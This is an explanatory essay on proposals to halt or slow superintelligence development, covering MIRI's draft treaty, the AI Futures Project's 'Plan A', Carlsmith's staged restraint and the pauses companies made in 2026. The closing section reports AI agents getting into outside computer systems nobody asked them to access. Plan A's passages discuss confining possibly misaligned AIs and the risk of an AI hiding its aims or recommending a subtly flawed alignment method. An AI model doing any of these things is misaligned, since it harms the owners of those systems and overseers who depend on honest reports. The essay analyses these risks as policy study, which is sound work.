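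For example, if the risk is 1% a year, humanity has a 37% chance of surviving 100 years. If doubling the rate of growth shortened this period to 50 years but raised the risk to 1.5% a year, the chance would rise to 47%. If the yearly risk also doubled, to 2%, the advantage would disappear. Superintelligence may be closer to the second case, or worse, because much of the danger comes from building it, and building it sooner leaves less time to make it safe. The argument from growth is stronger for technologies that make people richer without adding much danger, which could include many uses of existing AI.

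## An international halt to superintelligence

Bostrom's longer pauses would require rival developers in several countries to stop at the same time. MIRI, which once hoped that a single careful project could end the danger, now wants governments to arrange such a stop and maintain it for as long as alignment takes. MIRI's April 2026 *Summary* of its researchers' work on the subject calls the plan "Off Switch and Halt".

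The off switch consists of the laws, institutions and technical controls that governments would need to stop dangerous AI work everywhere and check that it had stopped. The halt is the decision to use it. MIRI separates the two because a government that sees no need for a halt might still want to be able to order one. Building the switch could take years, so governments would have to start before most of them wanted to use it. An AI disaster might then persuade them to agree on a short pause and later a long moratorium, though MIRI points out that they may not get such a warning.

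Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty for the halt in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They also work at MIRI, and they describe most of the draft's numbers as best guesses.

### Why MIRI turned to governments

The strategy MIRI described in 2017 depended on a minimal aligned AGI. In March 2023, Yudkowsky called in *Time* magazine for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with air strikes on rogue data centres if necessary. Barnett and Scher date MIRI's turn towards policy to the middle of that year. The change fits MIRI's pessimism about alignment. If researchers won't learn to align an AGI in time, nobody can safely use one for a pivotal act, and somebody has to delay catastrophe in another way.

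The halt resembles the plan to melt GPUs, but inspectors would enforce it instead of an AI. Yudkowsky imagined a machine that would stop anyone from networking more than one GPU, and the draft treaty would set the limit at 16 top-end AI chips outside a monitored building.

An international halt doesn't need the aligned AGI that would let one group carry out a pivotal act without anyone's permission. But two rival governments have to agree to the halt, bring in almost every other country and keep cooperating for decades. Scher and colleagues concede that governments still lack the will for this.

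A treaty can be worth attempting even if it will probably fail. Suppose a campaign for a halt has a 5% chance of saving humanity and a 1% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, through war or tyranny. By the earlier formula for risky acts, the campaign raises the chance of survival by 4.7 percentage points for a pessimist who puts that chance at 5% without it, and by 1.4 points for an optimist who puts it at 60%. So they could both support the campaign, even though they disagreed about the riskier act. The optimist should oppose it only if its chance of causing a catastrophe is above about 3.3%.

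### What the draft would ban

Countries that joined would promise not to develop superintelligence, which the draft defines as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can reliably tell before training a model what it will be able to do, so the draft limits computation instead. It counts floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations that chips perform:

- Nobody may use more than 10^24 FLOP to train a new model.
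- Nobody may use more than 10^23 FLOP for further training of a model that already exists.
- Training that uses more than 10^22 FLOP but stays within those limits needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and may use only methods on an approved list.
- Smaller training runs need no approval.

These limits are low. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above 10^24. People could keep using these models, many of which are already public and can't be recalled, but the limit on further training would prevent much improvement. The treaty's technical body could allow larger runs for purposes it considered safe, such as medicine and self-driving cars.

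When Scher and colleagues wrote the draft, they didn't think running existing models could do much to bring superintelligence closer. A model that can do useful AI research is a harder problem, because its users could discover better training methods without breaking any of the limits. Inspectors would then have to check what people were using models for, as well as whether they were training new ones. Scher and colleagues warn that this could become very expensive or even impossible if governments wait, and models have improved considerably since they wrote the draft.

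### Finding and watching the chips

The draft would require every cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips to be in a declared facility open to inspection. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals would break the rule by accident. Scher and colleagues calculate how quickly clusters of different sizes could reach the training limits, and how soon governments should have found them:

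| H100s in the cluster | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Registered by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2 minutes | 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 1.2 days | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years | Year 2 |
| 1 | 117 days | 32 years | Never |

The largest clusters are the easiest to find. An H100 draws 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need 70 megawatts before cooling, and satellites can detect the power lines and the heat. To find smaller clusters, governments would search sales records, interview the technicians who install them and protect whistleblowers, which would be slow. The treaty text gives governments 120 days to gather every covered cluster, but the appendix behind the table gives an expected time of two years for the smallest.

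Smuggled chips could be a serious gap in enforcement. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. If inspectors missed 1% of even 100,000 chips, someone who gathered those 1,000 chips could reach the 10^24 limit in 12 days.

New chips are easier to track because few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan makes around 90% of the most advanced processors for AI, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine essential to producing them. Inspectors would track each AI chip from the factory to a declared facility, and any factory they couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips. However, China is developing its own supply chain, and inspectors would have to monitor every new factory.

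Owners could keep their chips and go on running existing models. To check that nobody was secretly training a new one, inspectors could use cameras, measure power and heat, or rerun a sample of the declared work to see whether the results matched. They could also require slow cables between chips, since training currently needs much faster connections than running a finished model. Chips that nobody could check would have to be switched off.

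### Limits on research

Limits on chips aren't enough if researchers keep finding ways to do more with fewer of them. The draft would therefore restrict work on better training methods for general AI, on training across scattered sites, and on faster or more efficient AI chips. Some of this research would continue under supervision. Countries would have to ban the rest and could not fund, teach or publish it. Research on specific uses, such as drug discovery, would remain legal.

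Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but cite the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about nuclear weapons secret by default, even if a private citizen discovered it. To enforce the treaty's limits on AI research, officials would interview researchers, keep track of where they work and place auditors in some organisations. Monitoring the roughly 5,000 technical staff at the leading AI companies seems manageable, but about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions know the basics. A few people with ordinary computers could work on a new approach without anyone noticing, so the limits on research seem the hardest part of the treaty to enforce.

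### Cheating, refusing and leaving

An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would govern the treaty. It could order up to 20 surprise inspections a year in any one country, with access within 24 hours. But both members would have to agree to each inspection, so either could block a search of its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention, the draft's model for these inspections, is stricter because an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its council votes against it. However, no member requested one in the convention's first 25 years. Scher and colleagues rely on both governments to keep spying on each other, which would reveal some violations but wouldn't give inspectors access.

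A country accused of cheating would have five days to explain itself. If the council found a violation, it could demand more monitoring, take away chips or call for sanctions. As a last resort, members could use sabotage or military force against the project, and the others would agree not to treat this as aggression. The attacker would have to state its target publicly and stop once the danger was over. These rules might prevent some abuses, but attacking a data centre in the United States or China would still be dangerous.

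Nearly every country would have to take part in the halt. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China stopped too but no other country did, the halt might gain a couple of years. The draft would therefore deny AI chips and the equipment to make them to countries that refused to join, while members could buy chips and use them under supervision. Countries that refused could also face sabotage or attack if they pursued superintelligence.

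A member country could leave the treaty with 12 months' notice, but it would first have to surrender or disable its large clusters and chip-making equipment. After leaving, it would still face attack if it tried to build superintelligence.

### How long a halt could last

The treaty would have no end date. Scher and colleagues think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, but they want governments to be ready for one that lasts decades. *If Anyone Builds It* concedes that monitoring can't work forever, so humanity will need another solution, such as making researchers smarter.

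A rough formula shows how the limits wear down. The amount of training that a secret project can do, measured in today's terms, is

*N* × *s* × *a* × *T*

where *N* is the number of chips it has, *s* is the speed of each chip, *a* is how much more today's researchers could get from each operation with the project's better methods, and *T* is how long it runs before somebody stops it. The treaty tries to hold down all four. Suppose that over ten years cheats manage to double the number of chips they can hide, the speed of each chip and the efficiency of their methods. None of these changes is dramatic, but together they make the project eight times as powerful, and a run that would have taken two years takes three months.

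Better methods alone could defeat the limits. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen by a factor of three each year. At that rate, training that needs 10^24 FLOP today would need only 10^22 in just over four years, and nobody would have to report it. The authorities could lower the limits to keep up, but they would soon be regulating single chips:

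| Yearly gain in efficiency | Years until 10^22 FLOP does the work of 10^24 | Years until the 16-chip limit has to fall to one |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 4 | 2.5 |
| 1.5 times | 11 | 7 |
| 1.2 times | 25 | 15 |
| 1.1 times | 48 | 29 |

A halt of several decades therefore needs research controls that almost stop progress, and nobody knows whether such controls would work. Progress also comes in jumps. By the same estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven, which equals almost two years of ordinary progress.

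Politics may end the halt sooner. For the halt to have an even chance of lasting 30 years, its risk of collapse must stay below about 2.3% a year. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate a class of missiles, also with no end date, but the United States left that treaty in 2019, after 32 years, accusing Russia of cheating. Suspected cheating could do more damage to an AI treaty. Scher and colleagues recognise that leaders who feared a secret project might abandon the halt and build superintelligence themselves.

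They suggest several conditions for ending the halt safely. Alignment researchers would need years of success and broad agreement that their methods work, governments would need strong controls on misuse, and a cautious project under international supervision would build the superintelligence. But research that could meet these conditions may also weaken the halt. According to *If Anyone Builds It*, people who study how existing models work would probably learn enough to build much more efficient AIs long before they learned enough to align them. The authorities could keep such findings secret, but that would make it harder for alignment researchers to check each other's work.

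### Whether the enforcers could become tyrants

A world authority that can stop everyone from building AI might use its power for other purposes, and it might be impossible to remove. In 2023, Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, and Matthew Barnett (not MIRI's Peter Barnett) raised this objection to a long worldwide pause. Carlsmith favours slowing down but also worries that restraint could concentrate power. This danger is the strongest objection to the halt because a permanent tyranny could itself be an existential catastrophe.

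The draft gives some grounds for concern. The United States and China could amend the treaty without any other member's consent. Their governments would know where every large cluster was and would keep lists of AI researchers. They could also keep using existing models, including to monitor their own citizens. Inspectors would have less access to sensitive sites such as military data centres.

Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse. If a company builds an aligned superintelligence, they expect between one and ten people to control it. This is a good answer to anyone who expects the race to produce such a system, but it is less persuasive to someone who expects many companies and countries to have similar AIs and keep each other in check. MIRI researchers Barnett and Scher rated the risk of a bad permanent order under a halt as middling, no lower than under light regulation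 or mutual sabotage, but MIRI now calls the risk "relatively low" if many countries build the off switch together.

Two rivals that can veto each other on the council will find it hard to rule the world jointly, but the veto does much less to protect people from their own governments. That danger grows with time. A limit of 16 chips mostly affects businesses and laboratories. If better methods pushed the limit below one chip, officials would have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible. *If Anyone Builds It* guesses that holding AI back forever would take "draconian control of people's thoughts and activities", and opposes it. The objection is therefore much stronger against a permanent ban than against a ten-year one.

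Supporters of a halt can also reply that countries have restrained other dangerous technologies without a world government. The best example is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which took effect in 1970. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Today nine do. Inspectors monitor more than 700 nuclear facilities without governing the countries they inspect. Other things besides the treaty also discouraged countries from building bombs, including American protection of allied countries.

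The nuclear treaty has also failed to stop some countries from building bombs. India and Pakistan never signed it and built their own. North Korea signed, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006, and sanctions have not made it give up its weapons. The world has survived these failures, but Scher and colleagues say that nobody can be allowed to build a misaligned superintelligence even once. The nuclear treaty would have failed by their standard, although it would count as a considerable success at delaying the spread of nuclear weapons.

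The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975 with no inspections, did worse. The Soviet Union had helped to write it but secretly expanded its own biological weapons programme. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed bad meat, and Russia didn't admit the truth until 1992.

Large data centres are more like nuclear plants, since they are expensive, conspicuous and dependent on a few suppliers, while research on algorithms is more like work on germs, which a small team can do in an ordinary building. The precedents suggest that governments could restrict big training runs for a good while without tyranny. A long halt would also require stopping research on algorithms, and the precedents give much less reason to think that governments could do that without tyranny.

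### Where governments stand

In late 2025 tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it. The American and Chinese governments have begun discussing much smaller steps.

At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to start a dialogue between their governments on AI, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said one aim was to keep the most powerful models away from non-state actors. In September the two leaders met in Washington and agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reported that they planned another round of talks for November.

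On 10 November Bessent said the two countries also expected to exchange advice on testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the US side said the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reported. In its account of the meeting, China promised more cooperation on AI. But the leaders announced no major breakthrough, and EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI.

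None of these agreements limits what either country may train. Even the incident channel needs more work. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo explains that each government first has to make its own companies report serious incidents, and then both have to agree on which ones to pass on. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the September results might already be close to the most that US-China relations would allow.

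Scher and colleagues sketch a path to their treaty in which countries first make joint declarations and share information, then set up secure communication channels and give advance notice of large training runs, and later limit training. The present talks cover parts of the first two stages. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963 and signed their first treaty limiting long-range missiles in 1972. If AI diplomacy also took nine years, and training methods kept becoming three times as efficient each year, training a model to a given level of ability would take almost 20,000 times less computation by the time the treaty was ready.

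Chips are already a source of conflict between the two countries. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported that the Shenzhen meeting took place days after Washington moved to tighten its restrictions on China's access to AI technology. The draft treaty would instead allow China to buy chips if it let inspectors monitor how it used them. The longer the restrictions last, the more reason China has to make its own chips. If it does, it will have less to gain from the treaty's offer, and inspectors will have more factories to find.

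## A verified slowdown with checks at each stage

*AI 2040*, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, proposes slowing AI development instead of halting it. It is a long, detailed story in which the United States and China agree to a slowdown that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and his five co-authors call this "Plan A" because they recommend it, though they don't predict it will happen. According to *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an 80,000 Hours interview from the same month, they estimate a 5–20% chance that governments will adopt something like it. Kokotajlo thinks there would still be about a 15% chance of total catastrophe if governments did adopt it, but he considers every alternative worse.

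MIRI's draft treaty would hold AI near its present level until researchers had solved alignment. Plan A would let AI improve until it matched the best human experts, then hold it there while those AIs helped solve alignment.

### What the two countries would agree to

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) is by Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario but isn't one of its listed authors. Put together with Kokotajlo's account, the plan goes roughly like this:

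1. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, trace about 98.5% of the existing ones, and move them to licensed data centres that both sides' auditors can inspect.
2. Each government regulates its own companies. Other countries with large AI programmes or a part in making chips join later.
3. Both governments set the same ceiling on how capable AI may be, and raise it at the same time.
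4. In the mid-2030s they stop raising it, when AI has reached the level of top human experts.
5. They allow superintelligence only when researchers have solved alignment. If that takes longer than the story supposes, the pause continues.

Alexander thinks China might accept an enforced tie because it is losing the race. The monitoring equipment doesn't exist yet, but he expects it to take only a year or two to develop. Kokotajlo's team expects the first hardware to cost a few billion dollars, and later devices to add 0.1–1% to the price of each new data centre.

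Companies would have to publish their model designs, training methods, alignment techniques and the values they try to give their AIs. Kokotajlo told a reporter for Axios' *First look* that they should disclose "everything but the model weights", the numbers that make up a trained model. Customers' conversations would stay private. He hopes outsiders would then notice dangerous shortcuts, or a chatbot that subtly favours one candidate in an election.

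MIRI would forbid people to publish much of this research because it fears that better methods will let small groups build dangerous AI. Kokotajlo's team instead fears what companies will do in secret. Openness would also give companies less reason to look for new methods, since they couldn't keep the results from competitors. But nobody can withdraw a published idea, so governments that tried openness first could not go back to secrecy if MIRI turned out to be right about the danger.

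The authors also want several companies in several countries to reach similar levels of AI capability. Kokotajlo worries that otherwise one to three companies could take over most jobs while choosing their AIs' values in secret. If many companies sold similar AIs, customers and governments could compare them, and no company would have enough of a lead to carry out a pivotal act alone. There would also be more companies to inspect.

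The plan would slow AI much more than it would slow the economy. In the story, governments limit economic growth to one doubling per year, and by 2036–37 only 8% of Americans have jobs. Everyone else lives on a "citizen's dividend". Alexander expects AI at the permitted level to cure cancer by 2035. If he's right, fewer people would die waiting for superintelligence, which answers part of Bostrom's argument about those deaths.

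### Why the plan doesn't wait longer

Alexander worries mainly that the agreement would collapse during a longer delay. He points out that New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in 2026, and by his count the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. Governments might also have hidden chips. He reports the team's estimate that a secret project using the missing 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. Meanwhile, better chips and methods would make a secret project easier to hide.

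The estimate of a decade depends heavily on how fast methods improve. Carlsmith cites research finding that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability has halved about every eight months. At that rate, a project with 1.5% of the leader's computing power would take about four years to reach the level at which the leader had stopped. It would take ten years if efficiency improved by a factor of only about 1.5 a year. The two estimates are compatible, because reaching that level isn't the same as setting off an intelligence explosion, but four years is uncomfortably short. The plan tries to slow the improvement of methods by steering companies towards larger training runs.

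Carlsmith calls the difficulty of restricting research on methods a serious and possibly fatal barrier to pauses lasting decades. He is more hopeful about shorter pauses. He thinks a large group of countries could be reasonably confident, for at least a few years, that nobody was building an AI able to end the world. He also thinks these first years would be the most valuable for alignment research.

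### Putting AIs to work on alignment

The years at human level serve the same purpose as Arbital's copied researchers. Kokotajlo imagines a billion aligned AIs, each thinking 100 times as fast as a person. They would do 100 billion researcher-years of work per year, 200,000 times as much as Arbital's fifty copies. He finds it plausible that they could solve alignment in a few years, but suspects human researchers alone would fail even with a decade.

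Yudkowsky would count such AIs among the most dangerous kinds, and Plan A doesn't assume that the first ones would be trustworthy, so it would confine them. As Alexander describes it, the data centres' connections would be so slow that copying a model out would take decades, and guards would check everyone for storage devices on the way out. AIs from other companies and countries would watch for suspicious behaviour and report it to people. Researchers would also create some misaligned AIs on purpose, under tight control, to test whether they could escape.

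Alexander concedes that none of these measures would contain a superintelligence, which is why the ceiling has to stay where it is. Even below the ceiling, confinement is better at preventing escape than at preventing bad research. An AI could stay in its data centre and recommend an alignment method with a flaw that nobody else understood. Kokotajlo warns that a misaligned AI may hide its aims until it no longer needs to. The plan's first research task is therefore to make the AIs honest enough to help with the rest. If that fails, the other 100 billion researcher-years will be of very little use.

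Around 2040 in the story, governments give aligned AIs final control over things like nuclear weapons, so that no leader can use those weapons in a coup or break the agreement by force. People still make ordinary policy. The handover would remove the pressure to hurry, and Alexander would then let the AIs take until 2100 to develop superintelligence if they needed to. But it would be the least reversible step in the plan, because governments might never be able to take this control back. It would also come before anyone had built superintelligence, which the alignment work was ultimately for.

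### Meeting the standard again

In his essay on capability restraint, his term for slowing, steering or stopping AI development for safety's sake, Carlsmith warns against imagining a single pause. In that picture, researchers make a great deal of progress while everyone waits, and then the race resumes as before. He would rather have limits that apply again at each new level of AI. Before each step, developers would have to show that their safety methods were good enough for the next system. (He writes for himself, not for Anthropic.)

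He thinks this could work within one country much like aircraft regulation. A company would submit its evidence to an independent agency, which would approve or refuse the next step. Companies could still compete and keep their secrets from each other. The agency wouldn't build AI, so it wouldn't control the systems it approved.

Small risks add up over levels as they do over years, so the standard for each level has to account for the number of levels. If each of ten levels carried a 5% chance of catastrophe, the total chance would be about 40%.

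Carlsmith also wants regulators to adjust the standard if the limits aren't working well. Suppose approving the next system now carries a 10% risk of catastrophe, and another two years of research would reduce that to 4%. But a secret project might finish its own system first, and that system would carry a 60% risk. Waiting is then safer only if the chance of being overtaken is below about 11%. A regulator who ignored the secret project and insisted on 4% could make everyone less safe. However, companies would have a strong incentive to exaggerate the threat from secret projects to get early approval.

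Approval is harder between rival countries. To judge whether an American system was safe, an international agency would need to know how it worked, and the United States would assume that any Chinese staff would pass this information on to Beijing. Secret projects could then use the information too. Carlsmith suggests that new technology might let inspectors check a system without learning its secrets, but nobody has shown how to do this well enough. Rivals could instead share everything, as Plan A proposes, though Carlsmith expects the leading country's security services to find that very hard to accept. A third option is to approve no systems, but that would leave no way to end the delay.

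He is comparatively hopeful about regulation within a country. Kokotajlo has moved in a similar direction and now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first, then invite China to do the same.

### Is slowing down realistic at all?

For years, many people who worried about AI hardly considered slowing it down. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) complained that they would spend a decade and a half trying to design a perfectly good godlike AI, yet dismiss a slowdown as too ambitious because it meant coordinating a lot of people. She had no strong view on whether any particular slowdown was wise, but thought the first guess should be "probably".

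Her main evidence was that people often restrain valuable technologies. They have slowed nuclear power and genetically modified food, and almost nobody tries to clone humans. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacterium killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. Some technologies have developed slowly even without opposition. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939.

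These cases are good evidence that people don't have to build whatever is profitable, but weaker evidence that rival governments could restrain a technology that each thought might make it dominant. The vaccine example also shows that too much caution can kill many people. But Grace's aim was modest. She thought people were wrong to dismiss a delay because it couldn't last forever, or a rule because it would miss some projects.

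She also questioned whether coordination always means resisting temptation. People everywhere avoid eating sand because they know it is bad for them, and no treaty is needed. Similarly, a government that fully understood that its own superintelligence would probably kill it might not need much persuading to wait.

### Two countries that would both rather wait

Carlsmith, drawing on Grace, makes this more precise with two countries. Suppose you lead one of them:

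- If you build superintelligence first, there is a 50% chance of extinction. Otherwise your country shapes the world.
- If your rival builds it first, the chance is 60%, and otherwise your rival shapes the world.
- If neither of you rushes, the chance is 10%, and the world that follows is somewhere in between.

To compare your choices, we also have to say how much you like each world. Count extinction as 0, a world shaped by your country as 1, one shaped by your rival as 0.4, and the one in between as 0.7. Assume that whoever rushes alone gets there first, and that if you both rush, each has an even chance. These values and assumptions are only for illustration, but they give you the following expected results:

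| | Your rival rushes | Your rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
| You rush | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| You hold back | 0.16 | 0.63 |

If your rival rushes, you do better by rushing too, because being first lowers the risk of extinction and gives you a better world if you survive. But if your rival holds back, rushing adds 40 percentage points to the risk of extinction, which outweighs the better position you'd have if you survived. If your rival reasons the same way, either both of you will rush or both will wait, and neither will want to change course alone.

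Game theorists call this a stag hunt. Two hunters can catch a stag if they work together, but either can catch a hare alone, so each will stay with the stag only if he expects the other to stay. Trusting each other can be enough to keep them cooperating. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by betraying the other whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if they cooperated, so something outside the game has to stop them, such as a treaty with penalties.

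With the numbers above, holding back is the better choice if you think there is at least a 57% chance that your rival will too. If monitoring let you catch your rival rushing soon enough to still have a 40% chance of winning the race, that threshold would fall to 21%. So inspectors can help even if they never punish anyone. A government that publicly assumes its rival will cheat also gives that rival a reason to rush, which can make the assumption come true.

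The result no longer holds if a player doesn't believe in the danger. A leader who thinks superintelligence can't cause extinction expects 1 from rushing and 0.7 from waiting if the rival holds back, and 0.7 from rushing and 0.4 from waiting if the rival rushes. This leader will rush whatever the rival does, and won't want an agreement, because a shared slowdown is worth no more to the leader than a race. Carlsmith regards this as worse than a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides would welcome a deal that bound them both.

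Hatred of the rival can also break the slowdown. If you think a world run by your rival is as bad as extinction, and the world in between is worth 0.5, then when your rival waits, rushing gives you 0.50 and waiting gives you 0.45. You are then in a true prisoner's dilemma. Leaders can also misjudge the odds or act irrationally.

The situation could also be better than a stag hunt. In the table, only the winner's AI can kill everyone if both countries rush. If instead both build superintelligence and their alignment efforts fail independently, the chance of surviving is only 50% of 40%, or 20%. Rushing against a rival who rushes is then worth 0.14 and waiting is worth 0.16, so waiting is better whatever your rival does. Carlsmith argues that people shouldn't assume the real game is a prisoner's dilemma, though he doesn't claim that it favours waiting. His caution seems right, since fairly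 small changes in the numbers turn it from one game into another.

### When the limits come off

A common objection to pauses is that chips and ideas accumulate during them, so if the limits end suddenly, AI may advance faster than it would have without a pause. Kokotajlo takes this seriously and thinks that if Plan A's agreement collapsed, companies might have ten or even a hundred times as much computing power as when it began. If the speed of AI progress rises with the square root of computing power, an intelligence explosion that would have taken a year would take under four months with ten times the power, and about five weeks with a hundred times.

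His answer is to destroy the chips that countries added after the deal. Each country could hold a switch that disabled the other's new data centres. Alternatively, each could build its new data centres where the other could destroy them without bloodshed, such as Mongolia for American ones and Canada for Chinese ones. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz describes this as a version of MAIM in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*. One advantage over the original is that both sides would agree beforehand on what each could destroy.

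However, by the mid-2030s nearly everyone in the story would depend on those chips. Most Americans would have no job, and governments would tie the citizen's dividend to computing power. Destroying the new data centres would ruin both economies. That is a good reason not to cheat, but also a reason for governments to hesitate before carrying out the threat. A false alarm would also be a disaster.

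Destroying chips wouldn't remove the ideas, either. If the computation needed for a given result kept halving every eight months, it would be about 33,000 times smaller after ten years. Even if efficiency grew only 1.5-fold a year, it would be nearly 60 times smaller. The same number of chips could therefore be more dangerous than before.

Gradually raising the limit on AI capabilities is a better reply, at least while the agreement lasts. If developers may build a more capable system each time they meet the standard, less unused progress builds up to be released at once, and people have time to get used to each level. A complete halt would leave a wider gap between what AI companies could build and what they were allowed to build. Plan A would also open a gap during its long pause at human level, when a collapse of the agreement would be most dangerous.

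### Ground lost to less careful rivals

Alexander had raised one of the objections that Grace set out to answer. He suggested that safety campaigners would mostly slow down American companies, especially the most careful ones, which would let whoever cared least about safety shape the future. Plan A partly addresses this worry, since it would make China slow down too.

Even with verification, the leading country would give up more than its rival by slowing down, so it would need to be more confident that the other side would slow down too. Suppose the leader in Carlsmith's example would have an 80% chance of winning if both countries rushed. It would then need to be 68% sure that its rival would hold back before doing the same, while the rival would need to be only 34% sure of the leader. Under Plan A, the leader would also have to publish the methods that keep it ahead.

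A slowdown could do more harm than good if it let an authoritarian government catch up and then use AI to dominate the world permanently. Carlsmith thinks that people who worry about AI safety have been too reluctant to admit this. Governments could in principle keep everyone in their present position during a slowdown, but he expects that in practice democratic countries might lose some or all of their lead.

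Kokotajlo replies that Chinese progress depends largely on American progress, so slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too. This argument supports a short American slowdown before any agreement much more than a long one, because Chinese companies would have more reason to develop their own methods once they had no new American ones to copy.

### Political backlash

Badly judged limits might also turn people against AI safety without making anyone safer. According to Mowshowitz, the loudest objection to Plan A was that superintelligence isn't coming soon, so nobody should sacrifice much to prepare for it. If a government imposed strict limits and nothing alarming happened, many voters would conclude that these critics were right.

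A ceiling that rises in stages is easier to defend against this objection than a halt. If AI is improving slowly, companies will rarely reach the ceiling, and most of the cost will come from inspections and lost trade secrets. That cost is still real, and governments may not be able to tell in advance whether the ceiling is needed. Carlsmith therefore particularly emphasizes "building the brakes", or making it possible to slow down if stronger evidence of danger appears.

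A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement doubted that even frightened politicians would follow the plan. He thought that if voters came to hate AI companies, a candidate could win more easily by promising to take the companies over. That could defeat one of the plan's main purposes, which is to avoid concentrating power, because the government would then own all of its country's AI companies.

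Carlsmith thinks people are too quick to dismiss ambitious restraint because of present politics, which could change greatly as AI begins to transform the world. As with MIRI's treaty, a campaign for Plan A could be worthwhile even if it is likely to fail. Kokotajlo thinks people are more likely than not to lose control of AI if the race continues. If the chance of catastrophe is 55% with a race and 15% under Plan A, each percentage point a campaign adds to the plan's chance of adoption lowers the overall risk by 0.4 percentage points.

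Carlsmith disagrees with those who would abandon alignment research and put all their effort into an international ban. He expects many of the achievable delays to last only a few years, and alignment researchers would have to be ready to use that time.

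## Company pauses and proposed speed limits in 2026

AI companies have so far managed delays of weeks or months. These delays are the best available evidence of what happens when a developer holds back while its rivals can continue.

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. No major laboratory stopped. Musk signed the letter and launched his own AI company, xAI, four months later. *What’s Happening Now*, an anonymous commentary, finds essentially no change in the pace of development after the letter.

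Anthropic had also promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped the promise in February 2026, when it rewrote its safety policy. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. No company has such a lead in a close race, so the new policy exempts Anthropic from pausing when a pause would most hurt its competitive position.

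By June, Anthropic was arguing that the world would benefit from being able to slow AI down or stop it for a while, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. Anthropic loosely modeled the idea on arms-control agreements on intermediate-range nuclear missiles, according to Scientific American. OpenAI had argued a day earlier that no single laboratory should decide the pace and that democratic governments should set the rules.

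In late July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary, Fortune (2026) reported. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Almost half of the early signatories worked at Anthropic. Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

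The signatories wanted the ability to slow AI development, but not all of them wanted to use it soon. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz quotes one of them, Dean Ball, who says that most of the signatories he knows have in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate that is "still much faster than even today’s rate", which MIRI would probably not consider a slowdown.

### What the companies stopped

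Over the summer, OpenAI's AI agents got into outside computer systems that nobody had asked them to access. Agents from Anthropic and other companies did the same in less serious cases. The table shows some of the work that OpenAI and Anthropic stopped or held back in the following months.

| When | What stopped | For how long | Stated reason | Use of the time | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
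| After the July attack on Hugging Face | OpenAI: a quarter of its production engineering projects | A "security sprint" of unstated length | Securing its systems | Engineers used AI models to secure the systems | The other projects |
| September | OpenAI: training and evaluation of its most capable models | End date unclear | Safety and security | Safety and security work | Releases of frontier models |
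| November | Anthropic: pretraining of its next frontier model | At least six weeks, until January | Protecting the model from theft and improving alignment | Moving staff, fixing security flaws, revising training | Smaller research projects |
| By late November | Anthropic: general release of some newer models | Until it can detect misuse better | Misuse | Improving the detectors | Sales of models already on the market |
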